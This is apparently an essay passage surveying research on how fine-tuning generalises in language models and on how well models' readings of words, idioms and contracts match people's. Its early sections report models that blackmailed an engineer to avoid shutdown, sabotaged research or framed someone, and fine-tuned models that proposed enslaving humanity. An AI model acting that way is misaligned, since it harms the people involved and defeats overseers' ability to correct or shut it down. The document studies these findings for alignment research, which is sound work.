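*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, which was an accident. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used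 another model to score the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned (harmful, or hostile to people), compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For the later GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, the figure was about 50%. Some answers proposed that AIs should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and some of the models then behaved harmfully on unrelated tasks. The examples fit both "write code with security holes" and "be the kind of assistant that harms people who trust it". A control experiment suggests that the second reading matters. When users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, the harmful behavior did not spread to other tasks. The effect also appeared in a base model, so instruction training cannot be the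 sole cause.

People might well generalise in the same way. If a programmer put a security hole into every piece of work without telling you, you would stop trusting their advice about other things too, but you would judge them differently if you had asked for the holes. On this reading, emergent misalignment is a rather human-like inference, and it surprised the researchers who discovered it only because they had a narrower lesson in mind.

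Other results fit this reading less well. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the training examples in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning, meaning the pattern of numbers that a text produces inside the network. They tested 12 combinations of six models and four kinds of training data. The closer a question was to the training data, the worse the answers tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This pattern did not appear when they simply told a model to be evil.

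Li and colleagues also rewrote the training data in another format without changing its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into bits of code. This cut the effect by 52.5% on average. A person judging an adviser's character would presumably care much less about the format. As in the tank story, a feature that the trainers regarded as incidental partly determined what the network learned.

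If the spread is regular, developers may be able to forecast it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice in one domain and tested them in others. The two rates of unsafe answers followed roughly this line:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here p_trained is the rate in the training domain, such as medicine, and p_new is the rate in another domain, such as home repairs. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The intercept α and slope β depend on the pair of domains but were similar for most of the models. Changing the learning speed or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread to the new domain mainly by weakening what the model learned in the training domain.

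Training only part of the network did change the slope. For medicine and home repairs, it was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues adjusted only the three earliest layers and 0.37 when they adjusted only the last three. If the intercept were −1 in both cases (an invented value), a model that gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 42% of the time on the steeper line and 30% on the shallower one. The line is only a rough guide. When they predicted a model's unsafe answers from a line fitted to the other four models, it explained a median of 67% of the variation. Excessive flattery, by contrast, spread to new domains almost as strongly as it appeared in the original one, whichever layers they trained.

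*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports, for four behaviours and two models, that a behaviour learned under a standing instruction spreads less the further that instruction moves the model from its default character.

### How far the results hold

Models differ enormously in how much they generalise from narrow data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out items from the training domain. They express each change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

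Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 50% to 75% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest scores. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached too little of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design to have much effect, so its low score may not be a sign of progress. Part of Ministral's high score may come from a general loss of ability.

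They also found that a single rate of bad answers hides many differences in behaviour. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions from the original experiments, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code led to an average score of zero on those eight questions across the models, but it also led to more discriminatory answers.

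Some of the early results may also reflect the measurements more than anything the models learned about harm. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports a test with training data that expressed harmless aesthetic preferences. Of 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned, which is similar to the rates others had reported for deliberately harmful data. That figure is hard to explain if misalignment comes from models inferring malice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely an artefact of reply length in the training data. When the lengths were evened out, the models could be made worse and better again repeatedly.

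Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested how well one can predict what a model will infer. They raised one of 24 traits at a time in three models and recorded how the other traits changed. When they used fine-tuning, they trained on only 50 examples of each trait. Predictions based on which traits go together in people had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the results. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts, made without seeing the results, reached about 0.35. The best predictor was the result of the same fine-tuning on other models, at 0.71.

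The models share biases with one another, but these overlap only partly with human psychology. The sharpest mismatch concerned cooperation. Training models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on Hunter and colleagues' scale, and also more punitive, whereas human psychology predicts that both would decrease. Fifty examples of cooperating might teach a model to go along with what people ask, though whoever wrote the examples presumably meant something else by the word.

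### Teaching the reason as well as the verdict

Anthropic met the same problem when it tried to correct its own models. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the tests, with replies in which the assistant never took the unethical option. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

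They then generated new replies to the same kind of dilemma that also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, and the rate dropped to about 3%. Roughly 85 million tokens of such data reduced it to about 1%. But these gains did not extend to separate automated audits, which look for misbehaviour in other situations. The same pattern appears in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations very different from those dilemmas it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model for which Anthropic had revised its methods.

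A different kind of training did carry over. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the test dilemmas as training on the 85 million tokens of test-like data, and the resulting model also did best on the audits. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs helped too, and in one experiment a large set of them cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

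The eight concepts that remained possible at the park gate suggest a plausible explanation. A verdict on one dilemma rules out only the concepts that get that dilemma wrong, so any number of similar verdicts can leave "refuse when the situation looks like this" as a possible rule. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong also applies to dilemmas that the examples never mention, and it supplies some of the considerations that Yudkowsky said labels leave out. Kutasov and colleagues have a similar impression that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, but they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They mostly tested two small to mid-sized models, and their audits cover a limited range of misbehaviour.

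One comparison does support the explanation. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. When this step was left out and the kinds of dilemma stayed the same, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, only slightly below the initial 22%.

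## Agreement with human judgements on word meaning

If a learner's biases determine how broadly it applies a word, one way to test whether a machine's biases resemble ours is to ask people and the machine about the same words. Psychologists were collecting people's answers long before language models existed. Their data include how likely people think a "probable" event is, how strongly they associate hundreds of nouns with sound or movement, and which of three objects they pick as the odd one out. Models match people's answers very well on some of these comparisons and badly on others that seem very similar.

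### What a correlation leaves out

Suppose a parks office closes its riverside path whenever the chance of flooding is 25% or more, but the warnings it receives use words instead of percentages. The office asks a panel of residents what percentage each word suggests and averages their answers, then asks two language models the same question. The numbers here are invented.

| Word | Residents | Model A | Model B |
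|---|---|---|---|
| unlikely | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| possible | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| probably | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| almost certain | 90 | 100 | 70 |

Both models have a correlation of exactly 1 with the residents. The formula shows why:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the residents' figure for word i, yᵢ is the model's, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the words. The formula uses only the distance of each xᵢ from x̄ and each yᵢ from ȳ. Model A puts every word ten points too high, which raises its average by ten points and leaves the distances unchanged. Model B halves every distance, and the halving cancels out between the top and bottom of the fraction. Yet when a warning calls flooding "unlikely", the residents would expect an open path, and an office that relied on either model would close it. The average gap in points (10 for model A, 12.5 for model B) shows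 this disagreement, but the correlation does not.

A correlation also means little until one knows how well people agree with one another. The human ceiling is how closely one group of people agrees with another on the same task, and it is the most that anyone can ask of a model. A common way to estimate it is to split a panel at random into two halves, correlate the halves' averages, and repeat this many times. Since half a panel gives a noisier average than a whole one, a correction known as the Spearman–Brown formula then estimates what two full panels would have reached:

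R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

In this formula, r is the correlation between two small groups and R is the expected correlation between two groups k times as large. A full panel is twice the size of a half, so k is 2, and if the halves correlate at 0.80, two full panels should correlate at 1.6 / 1.8, or about 0.89.

The ceiling rises with the size of the panel, because individual quirks cancel out when many people's judgements are averaged. Two strangers' judgements might correlate at only 0.25, while the averages of two panels of thirty such people would correlate at about 0.91. A ceiling above 0.9 therefore measures agreement between group averages, and a typical person may fall well short of it.

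### Words for how likely something is

Real models behave rather like model A. Kejriwal (2026), in *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI*, summarises a study that he and two colleagues published in *npj Complexity*. He writes that a model might use "likely" for an 80% chance, while a reader assumes something closer to 65%. The study tested 17 phrases on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA models and ERNIE-4.0, all of which are now old. Ballon, in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, a news article from Kejriwal's university, reports statistically significant differences between the models and people on 13 of the phrases. The models agreed closely with people on extremes such as "almost certain" and less well on phrases in the middle. In several cases GPT-3.5 came closer to people than the more advanced GPT-4.

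Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions of probability, and compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and almost exactly matched the human averages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Overall, they rated the other expressions higher than people did, both positive ones like "likely" and negative ones like "unlikely". The gap looked about two points larger for the negative expressions, but Petridis and colleagues consider that difference only suggestive.

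The two studies are compatible, though one stresses how models differ from people and the other how closely they match. With enough answers, even a modest difference becomes statistically significant, and in both studies the models interpreted "likely" as a stronger word than people do.

Even a small difference in meaning can matter in medicine. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", patients will tend to assume a lower risk than the model associates with that word. A model can also read a person's "unlikely" as a higher risk than the person meant. Ballon imagines a doctor who notes that serious side effects of a vaccine are "unlikely", meaning one or two percent, and asks an AI assistant to turn her notes into an email. The email warns of "a meaningful risk", and the patient considers skipping the shot.

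People place "unlikely" further from even odds than "likely". In the averages of Mosteller and Youtz, the percentages for the two words add up to 85 instead of 100. *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* reports 1967 data from 188 people, who put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found the same asymmetry for most expressions, and got consistent results from three different ways of asking. The models' figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, so the models treat the two words more symmetrically than people do.

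The number a model gives for a word might have little to do with how it uses the word. Petridis and colleagues checked this by giving each model a random number, asking for a word to describe it, and then asking separately what number the word stands for. GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number on average. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average, and four of the smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral-7B, had larger errors than that.

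When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation along with the number, most models gave more consistent answers, but the answers were no closer to people's. A few went badly wrong. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it estimated how likely anyone was to type such an oddly punctuated prompt.

In an earlier experiment by Belém and colleagues, models gave the same word a higher number when it was attached to a statement that the models rated as true. People did this too, but much less. A model that does this is letting its own opinion of the statement affect its interpretation of what the speaker meant.

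### When people disagree

The largest gap between the models and people was on "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37% on average. But perhaps hardly anyone thinks "possible" means 37%, because people split into two groups, one reading it as close to 0% and the other as close to 50%. If everyone in the first group said 0% and everyone in the second said 50%, an average of 37% would put about three quarters of people in the second group, and the models' answer would be close to the majority reading. Real answers vary more than this, but much of the models' apparent error may come from averaging the answers of people who understand the word differently.

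A better comparison uses the whole spread of people's answers. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) does this for what readers infer from a sentence, rather than for the meaning of single words. Its 210 items pair a sentence such as "A drought occurred in the region" with a possible result, such as "The crops perished" or "The water became contaminated". Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each result from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each one 30 times. A new panel of people rated 30 of the items, and the two panels' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98.

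On individual items, people's answers formed a single peak instead of splitting into camps as they do over "possible". The peak was narrow for results that nearly everyone found likely or unlikely and wide for those in between. People never closely agreed that a result had a middling chance.

The models matched people on the clear cases and tended to avoid the middle of the scale. Kamath and colleagues compared the spread of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how many points the ratings in one set would have to move, on average, to match the other set. Every model was much further from the people than the second panel was. Pooling all the models' answers reduced the distance but did not close the gap. Telling models to answer as particular kinds of people did not close it either. When Kamath and colleagues turned up the setting that makes answers more random, models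 often produced gibberish before their answers became as varied as people's.

The lack of variety is partly to be expected, because thirty answers from one model are more like one person answering thirty times than a panel of thirty people, and we expect one person's answers to vary less than a panel's. The models' avoidance of the middle is harder to excuse, because their typical answers were also wrong there, while the second panel's were not. Someone who relies on a model for a borderline case may get a firm answer to a question that divides people. Longer reasoning is a weak warning sign, at least for Gemini 3, which wrote more reasoning on items that people disagreed about (rank correlation 0.50).

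Which people a system should match depends on who the words are for. Kamath and colleagues recruited native English speakers in Britain, the United States and Canada. The students who judged slang in another study were about 19 on average, so they are good judges of campus slang but probably poor judges of a bylaw. A medical leaflet should use "unlikely" as patients understand it, even if doctors use it differently. If the relevant people disagree among themselves, reporting the split would be more useful than matching the average. A simpler remedy in conversation, which Ballon quotes Kejriwal as recommending, is for the system to ask what the user means by a word like "unlikely", or at least show how it is reading it.

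### Idioms, sarcasm and slang

Figurative language such as "break a leg" tests whether a system can look past literal meaning. Bollepally, Sloman-Moll and Yamauchi (2026), in *Can LLMs Interpret Figurative Language as Humans Do?*, asked 211 students at Texas A&M University to rate sentences on a scale from 1 to 10. Each of the 240 sentences came with 40 questions, such as whether it was sarcastic, positive or concerning, and each student rated about 32 sentences. Half the sentences were plain, emotional, funny, sarcastic, idiomatic or slangy, such as "Just bite the bullet" and "This food is gas". The other half were altered versions meant to lose the effect, such as "Eat the bullet", though some of these still make sense, such as "The dog adopted me today".

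Four models answered the same questions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the others (Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B) are small, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

Bollepally and colleagues measured agreement on surface similarity by averaging the ratings for each kind of sentence and correlating each model's averages with the students'. GPT-4's correlation was 0.74 with one version of the instructions and 0.76 with another, and Llama's was about 0.3. Two random halves of the students correlated with each other at between 0.95 and 1.00.

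The researchers measured structural similarity by treating each sentence's 40 ratings as a position in space and calculating the distance between every pair of sentences. They then correlated the model's distances with the students' to test whether sentences that people rate similarly also get similar ratings from the model. GPT-4 scored 0.63 and 0.64, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between the halves of the student group. Like an ordinary correlation, this measure would not detect a model that rated everything two points too high, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the distances.

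The paper's conclusion is that models agree with people on the surface but organise meaning differently. GPT-4's results do not clearly support this. Its structural scores are lower than its surface scores, but the ceiling is lower too, and GPT-4 reaches roughly four fifths of the ceiling on both measures. There is better support for the finding that agreement depended on the type of sentence. Models did best on plain and emotional sentences, where the words themselves carry most of the meaning, and worse on sarcasm, idioms and slang. The sentences came without context, and people usually need some to tell whether "I love your shoes. Great shoes. What a surprise!" is an insult.

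### Abstract words

The worst results for recent models come from a task that sounds easy, listing whatever comes to mind on reading a word. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated with models two older experiments in which people had done this. For "art", someone might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or the idea of creativity. Many psychologists think that people understand abstract words through such links to what they have seen, felt and done, and call this grounding.

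In the first experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models for four properties of each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted every answer into one of four categories: things one can perceive or do, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. This gave each word a profile, such as half feelings and half verbal associations. For each category, they correlated each model's shares with people's across all the words, then averaged the four correlations. A high score means, for example, that the words that make people think of feelings also tend to make the model list feelings.

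The best model scored about 0.37, compared with an estimated human ceiling of about 0.97. Larger models did no better. Llama 3.1 70B and the small Qwen3 8B scored highest, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.26. The models listed many more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer feelings. Their answers were also much more like one another's than like people's, even though several companies had built the models.

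The second experiment used 236 other abstract words, five properties for each, and a different set of categories. The best models reached about 0.33 (0.36 in the paper's full table of results), against a ceiling of 0.91.

Chlapanis and colleagues then asked the same models to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 named dimensions, such as emotion, morality, colour and time. This time the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.76 against a ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did much better, with the Gemma 3 models scoring 0.30 at 4 billion parameters, 0.56 at 12 billion and 0.71 at 27 billion.

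So the models have a good deal of information about which words people connect with feelings, and they use it when the question mentions feelings but mostly leave it out when they are free to say anything. Chlapanis and colleagues also examined two Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features. Some features tracked people's ratings on particular dimensions, and amplifying one linked to internal states raised the share of properties describing internal states in the model's lists by 9.4 percentage points.

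The size of the gap depends on which ceiling is used. For ratings, the paper's appendix gives an average ceiling of 0.78 instead of 0.89, and if that is right, the best models are almost as close to people as a second panel of people would be. For free listing, the ceiling of 0.91 is for panels of about 30 people. Working backwards from it with the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of about 0.25 between two individuals, so one person's correlation with a whole panel should be about √(0.25 × 0.91), or 0.48. This rough estimate assumes that everyone's lists are equally informative. The models still fall short of it, but by much less than in the published comparison. The 0.48 figure is the fairer standard for judging whether a model answers like a person, but a model that has to stand in for people in general should be held to 0.91.

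Some of the gap in the first experiment may come from the method. The original study was in German, and the models worked with English translations. A language model sorted the answers into categories and agreed with a human expert on 67% of them, while two human coders in the original study had agreed on 77%. However, when people re-sorted the answers of three models, the scores hardly changed. The gap was also large in the second experiment, which used different words and categories, so the method is unlikely to explain all of the gap.

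Chlapanis and colleagues say that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but their figures also show a smaller gap for concrete ones, where the best score was 0.53 against a ceiling above 0.9. They also expect that scaling and more text will not close the gap, because training on text rewards predicting words from other words. This may be right, but developers have also trained these models to give informative answers, and an informative answer about "justice" reads like an encyclopedia entry. Running the experiment on base models, which have not had that training, would help separate the two explanations.

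It is also unclear how much free listing has to do with interpretation. Someone may never think to mention fear when asked about "risk" and still understand what a frightened person means by it. The free-listing result matters more when a system has to decide what is relevant. A parks office that asks a model to mark which letters express grief is setting something like the rating task, and can reasonably expect good results. If it asks the model to describe what visitors value about "peace" in the park, the answer may include words like "calm" and "harmony" but little about personal associations, such as the bench where a visitor's father used to sit. Good ratings also do not show that a model can apply a concept. A model may know that "justice" has to do with morality without knowing whether a verdict was just.

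### Concepts that models and people share

The evidence for shared concepts is most encouraging for concrete objects. The largest collection of human judgements about them is THINGS, which has 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects, far more than most studies of word meaning can draw on. Its 12,340 participants saw three pictures at a time and chose the object least like the other two. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes how to give a network the same task. The network processes the three pictures, the two that produce the most similar patterns of numbers inside it count as the pair, and the third is the odd one out.

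*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) went further and predicted people's choices from a language model trained only on text. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the model fell short of the ceiling of about 68%, which the study estimated from how often people agree with one another. The ceiling is low because many of these questions have no good answer. If the pictures show a spoon, a boat and a violin, one person may group the two wooden things and another the two that fit indoors. The model's representations also helped to predict ratings that depend on context, across 52 pairings of a category with a feature. A dolphin and a shark, for example, are similar in size, but people think the shark is far more dangerous. A model trained only on text can evidently learn much of how people sort objects they have seen.

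Text seems to carry less about the senses and the body. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models agreed strongly with people on matters like emotion but less well on sensation and movement, and GPT-4, which had also learned from images, did better than GPT-3.5. The sensory weakness has since largely disappeared, at least in ratings. The strongest 2026 models scored between 0.84 and 0.89 on the sensory dimensions in the rating task of Chlapanis and colleagues. Scores on movement were still lower, at 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

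The choice of task can affect how closely a model appears to agree with people. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, a 2023 study of GPT-3, found that people's concepts had much the same structure whether they listed an object's features, chose which of two objects was more similar to a third, or rated pairs for similarity. GPT-3's structure changed with the task. Its ratings of pairs accounted for less than half of the variation in the structure found in people, while its lists and choices accounted for more. A study using only one of these tasks could therefore have found either good or poor agreement with people, depending on the task.

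### Predicting what people will choose

Centaur's developers fine-tuned a language model on Psych-101, a large collection of data from 160 psychological experiments, to predict what the participants did. The other models learned from text and images in general, so Centaur provides a different sort of evidence. Its success shows what one can teach a language model about human behaviour, but is weaker evidence of what an ordinary one has picked up by itself.

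According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, the developers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the remaining 10%. It accurately predicted their choices, as well as choices in scenarios that were not in its training data. The second result is more impressive, since a new participant in a familiar experiment will mostly do what earlier ones did.

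Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the tasks. They altered its instructions and concluded that it has a fundamental limitation in understanding them. This is a serious objection to using Centaur to predict how people would respond to a new instruction. But it does not explain the result on unfamiliar scenarios, which Liu and Ding did not address.

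Other critics argue that even accurate predictions would not make Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that the same method could model data from any domain, including data not produced by people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test of outputs alone cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not.

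These objections matter for psychology, but they matter less if the question is only whether a system gives the same judgements as people. They still bear on how far the agreement extends. An article in Science (2025) reports complaints that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. People forget digits because their memory is limited. A system that learned to match them on short lists without having the same limit will diverge from them on longer lists, and testing it only on short lists would not reveal this.

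## Readings that change when the question is reworded

A reader who has grasped a text is stable, which means that the verdict stays the same when only the form of the question changes. If v(x, w) is the verdict on case x when the question has wording w, a stable reader satisfies

v(x, w₁) = v(x, w₂)

for any two wordings that ask the same thing. An unstable system has no single interpretation function of the kind Mancoridis and colleagues describe, because its verdict also depends on the wording.

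A model can match people well on average and still change its verdicts when the question is reworded. Suppose it agrees with the majority on 83 of 100 cases under each of two wordings. Its verdicts stay the same if it misses the same 17 cases both times, but change on 34 cases if the two sets of misses don't overlap. A test with only one wording can't distinguish these two possibilities.

A system that approves every claim gives stable answers when questions are reworded, so stability alone doesn't show that a system interprets material as people do. Some rewordings also change what is being asked. For example, a good reader may answer "Would linguists accept this sentence?" differently from "Would ordinary speakers accept it?"

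### Asking a model what "landscaping" means

American judges often give a legal text its "ordinary meaning", the meaning that ordinary speakers would take from it. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024) raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked language models for the word's ordinary meaning and described doing so in a separate opinion. He reasoned that the models could predict how people ordinarily use words because they had learned from everything from novels and dissertations to "gossip rags and comment threads". He later asked models about "physically restrained", in a case about whether threatening someone with a gun counts as physically restraining them, and by then he described the models more modestly, as an aid alongside dictionaries.

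The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had already proposed something similar for contracts in *Generative Interpretation* (2023). They worried that judges, like other people, overestimate how many others share their reading, a tendency called false consensus bias. One of their examples is a fertilizer firm whose burglary insurer refused to pay because the burglars had left tyre marks but no visible marks from tools. A survey could show what policyholders expect such a clause to mean, but a model might be a cheaper substitute. Judges already use AI for other work. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites a December 2025 survey in which 61.6% of the federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work.

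Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested the idea by giving 15 models 138 invented insurance claims modelled on real policies, each in nine wordings. They mostly chose models with little training beyond text prediction, because Newsom's argument rests on the amount of text that models learn from. The strongest model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. An earlier study had collected about 30 people's verdicts on each claim.

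In one claim, a sculptor named Belinda has a home policy that covers damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her work in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Two of the nine wordings of the question amount to "Is Belinda covered?" and "Do you disagree that Belinda is covered?" Three imaginary readers might answer as follows.

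| Reader | "Is Belinda covered?" | "Do you disagree that she is covered?" | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks that paint is not water | no | yes | not covered, both times |
| Thinks that any leak counts | yes | no | covered, both times |
| Says yes to everything | yes | yes | covered, then not covered |

A reader who always said "yes", or picked the first option where the question offered a choice, would find the claim covered under five of the nine wordings and not covered under the other four. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 claims, which is hard to explain if it was considering the claims at all.

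For 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim, at least one wording produced a different verdict from the others. The other nine were unanimous, and about eight would have been if each verdict were a coin toss. This result reflects badly on the weaker models, but GPT-4 was much more consistent than chance. On 120 of the claims, only one or two of its nine verdicts differed from the rest.

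The wordings also differ in difficulty. Two thirds of the dissenting verdicts came from just four of them, including "Do you disagree with the statement that Belinda is not covered?", which many people would have to read twice. Without those four, GPT-4 gave the same verdict every time on 92 claims, but it still changed its verdict on the other 46, a third of the total, in response to changes such as asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". People answered only one form of the question, so there is a human benchmark for agreement on these claims but not for stability across wordings.

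GPT-4 came closest to people's judgments when the question was worded most plainly. Its probabilities then accounted for 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought a claim was covered (R² = 0.60, a correlation of about 0.77). Purushothama and colleagues chose the cutoff between "covered" and "not covered" that best fit the human answers. Even with that cutoff, GPT-4 matched the majority on only 83% of claims, while always answering "covered" would have matched it on 61%. The largest instruction-trained Llama model reached an R² of 0.52, and none of the others exceeded 0.27.

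Belinda's claim was one of GPT-4's worst misses. It strongly favoured paying her, but only 17% of people did. The wording of the question may have contributed. The models were told to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is one. People were asked only whether the policy covered the claim, which left them free to notice the paint.

Purushothama and colleagues warn that an interested party could also exploit this by "prompt shopping", or rewording a question until the model gives the answer they want. On 133 of the 138 claims, GPT-4 returned both verdicts somewhere among the nine wordings, so the policyholder's lawyer and the insurer's lawyer could each have found a favorable answer to show the judge.

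### What the proponents answer

An earlier critic, Jonathan Choi, had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found the answers very sensitive to phrasing. Arbel and Hoffman reply that people are unreliable too. By their recalculation, GPT-4.1's verdict changed on at most 3% of the paraphrases in two of the disputes, on 2 to 9% in a third, and on roughly 30 to 50% in the other two. All five came from the most contested questions that reach appeal courts, where people would probably disagree as well. On Choi's questions about meanings, such as whether a taco is a sandwich, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the average answer. GPT-4.1 was about 20 points away and Claude Opus 4.1 about 23.

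These figures are a good reason not to trust any one reader. But they measure disagreement between people, while prompt shopping exploits changes in a single reader's answers. A lawyer can privately try hundreds of phrasings on a model in an afternoon, which would be much harder with a witness.

Arbel and Hoffman's better argument is a new experiment, which responds to the objection from James Grimmelmann and other critics that legal meaning offers no accessible right answer for checking a model. They hid a clause in a real contract and asked readers to choose what it had said from four options, so the original clause supplied the right answer. Lay readers were right 55% of the time and lawyers 59%. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 88%. On 119 further contracts, most of them filed in 2026, the models chose correctly 87% of the time, and the two with published training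 cut-offs did as well on contracts filed after those dates.

The result shows that the rest of a contract reveals more about a missing term than many scholars had assumed. It is weaker evidence about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", because the hidden clause records what two parties agreed, while ordinary meaning depends on how the public would read a word. The closest thing to a right answer about ordinary meaning is a survey of the public.

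The same experiment tested whether the models change their answers when they should. Arbel and Hoffman redrafted each contract to favour the other side but kept the questions the same. Accuracy fell to 60%, and the researchers describe the models as "excessively obstinate" about these contracts. Among the 119 contracts, the models were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market default and 60% of the time when it departed from that default. All six models missed the same five clauses, and a rough check by another model classified all five as reversing a convention.

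Agreement among models can mislead. One contract covered bottles that a manufacturer had made based on its customer's forecast. In 84 runs, the models correctly concluded that the customer had to pay for the bottles, but none gave the right price when asked a follow-up question. In 81 of those runs, the model chose the price in the contract's first section, although a hidden clause set a different one. A judge who reran the price question to check the answer would usually have got the same wrong price.

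Arbel and Hoffman also asked three models who should win various disputes, once with the question naming one party and once with it naming the other. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time, and Arbel and Hoffman say that they rarely changed. However, a change in roughly one dispute in seven would matter a good deal to the losing side.

They want judges to keep deciding cases, with lawyers submitting a model's output as evidence. Lawyers would disclose the model, its version, its settings and the exact prompt, so that the other side can run its own query. Parties could also agree on a model in a "choice of model" clause when they sign, which would stop them from shopping for a model afterwards. The clause would do less to stop them from shopping for a wording, because they cannot agree on a prompt for a dispute that has not yet arisen. Disclosing the prompt a lawyer used also does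 not reveal the ones the lawyer tried and dropped. The main protection is therefore the opponent's own query, provided that the opponent also has the resources to look for a better wording.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), by Grimmelmann and two colleagues, raises an objection that would hold even if models' readings were accurate. It argues that people accept judges' opinions because they see them as principled reasoning from the sources to a conclusion, and that a model can produce persuasive legal prose without doing that reasoning. Arbel and Hoffman partly agree, since they would still have a judge weigh the output and give reasons.

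### Whether newer models are steadier

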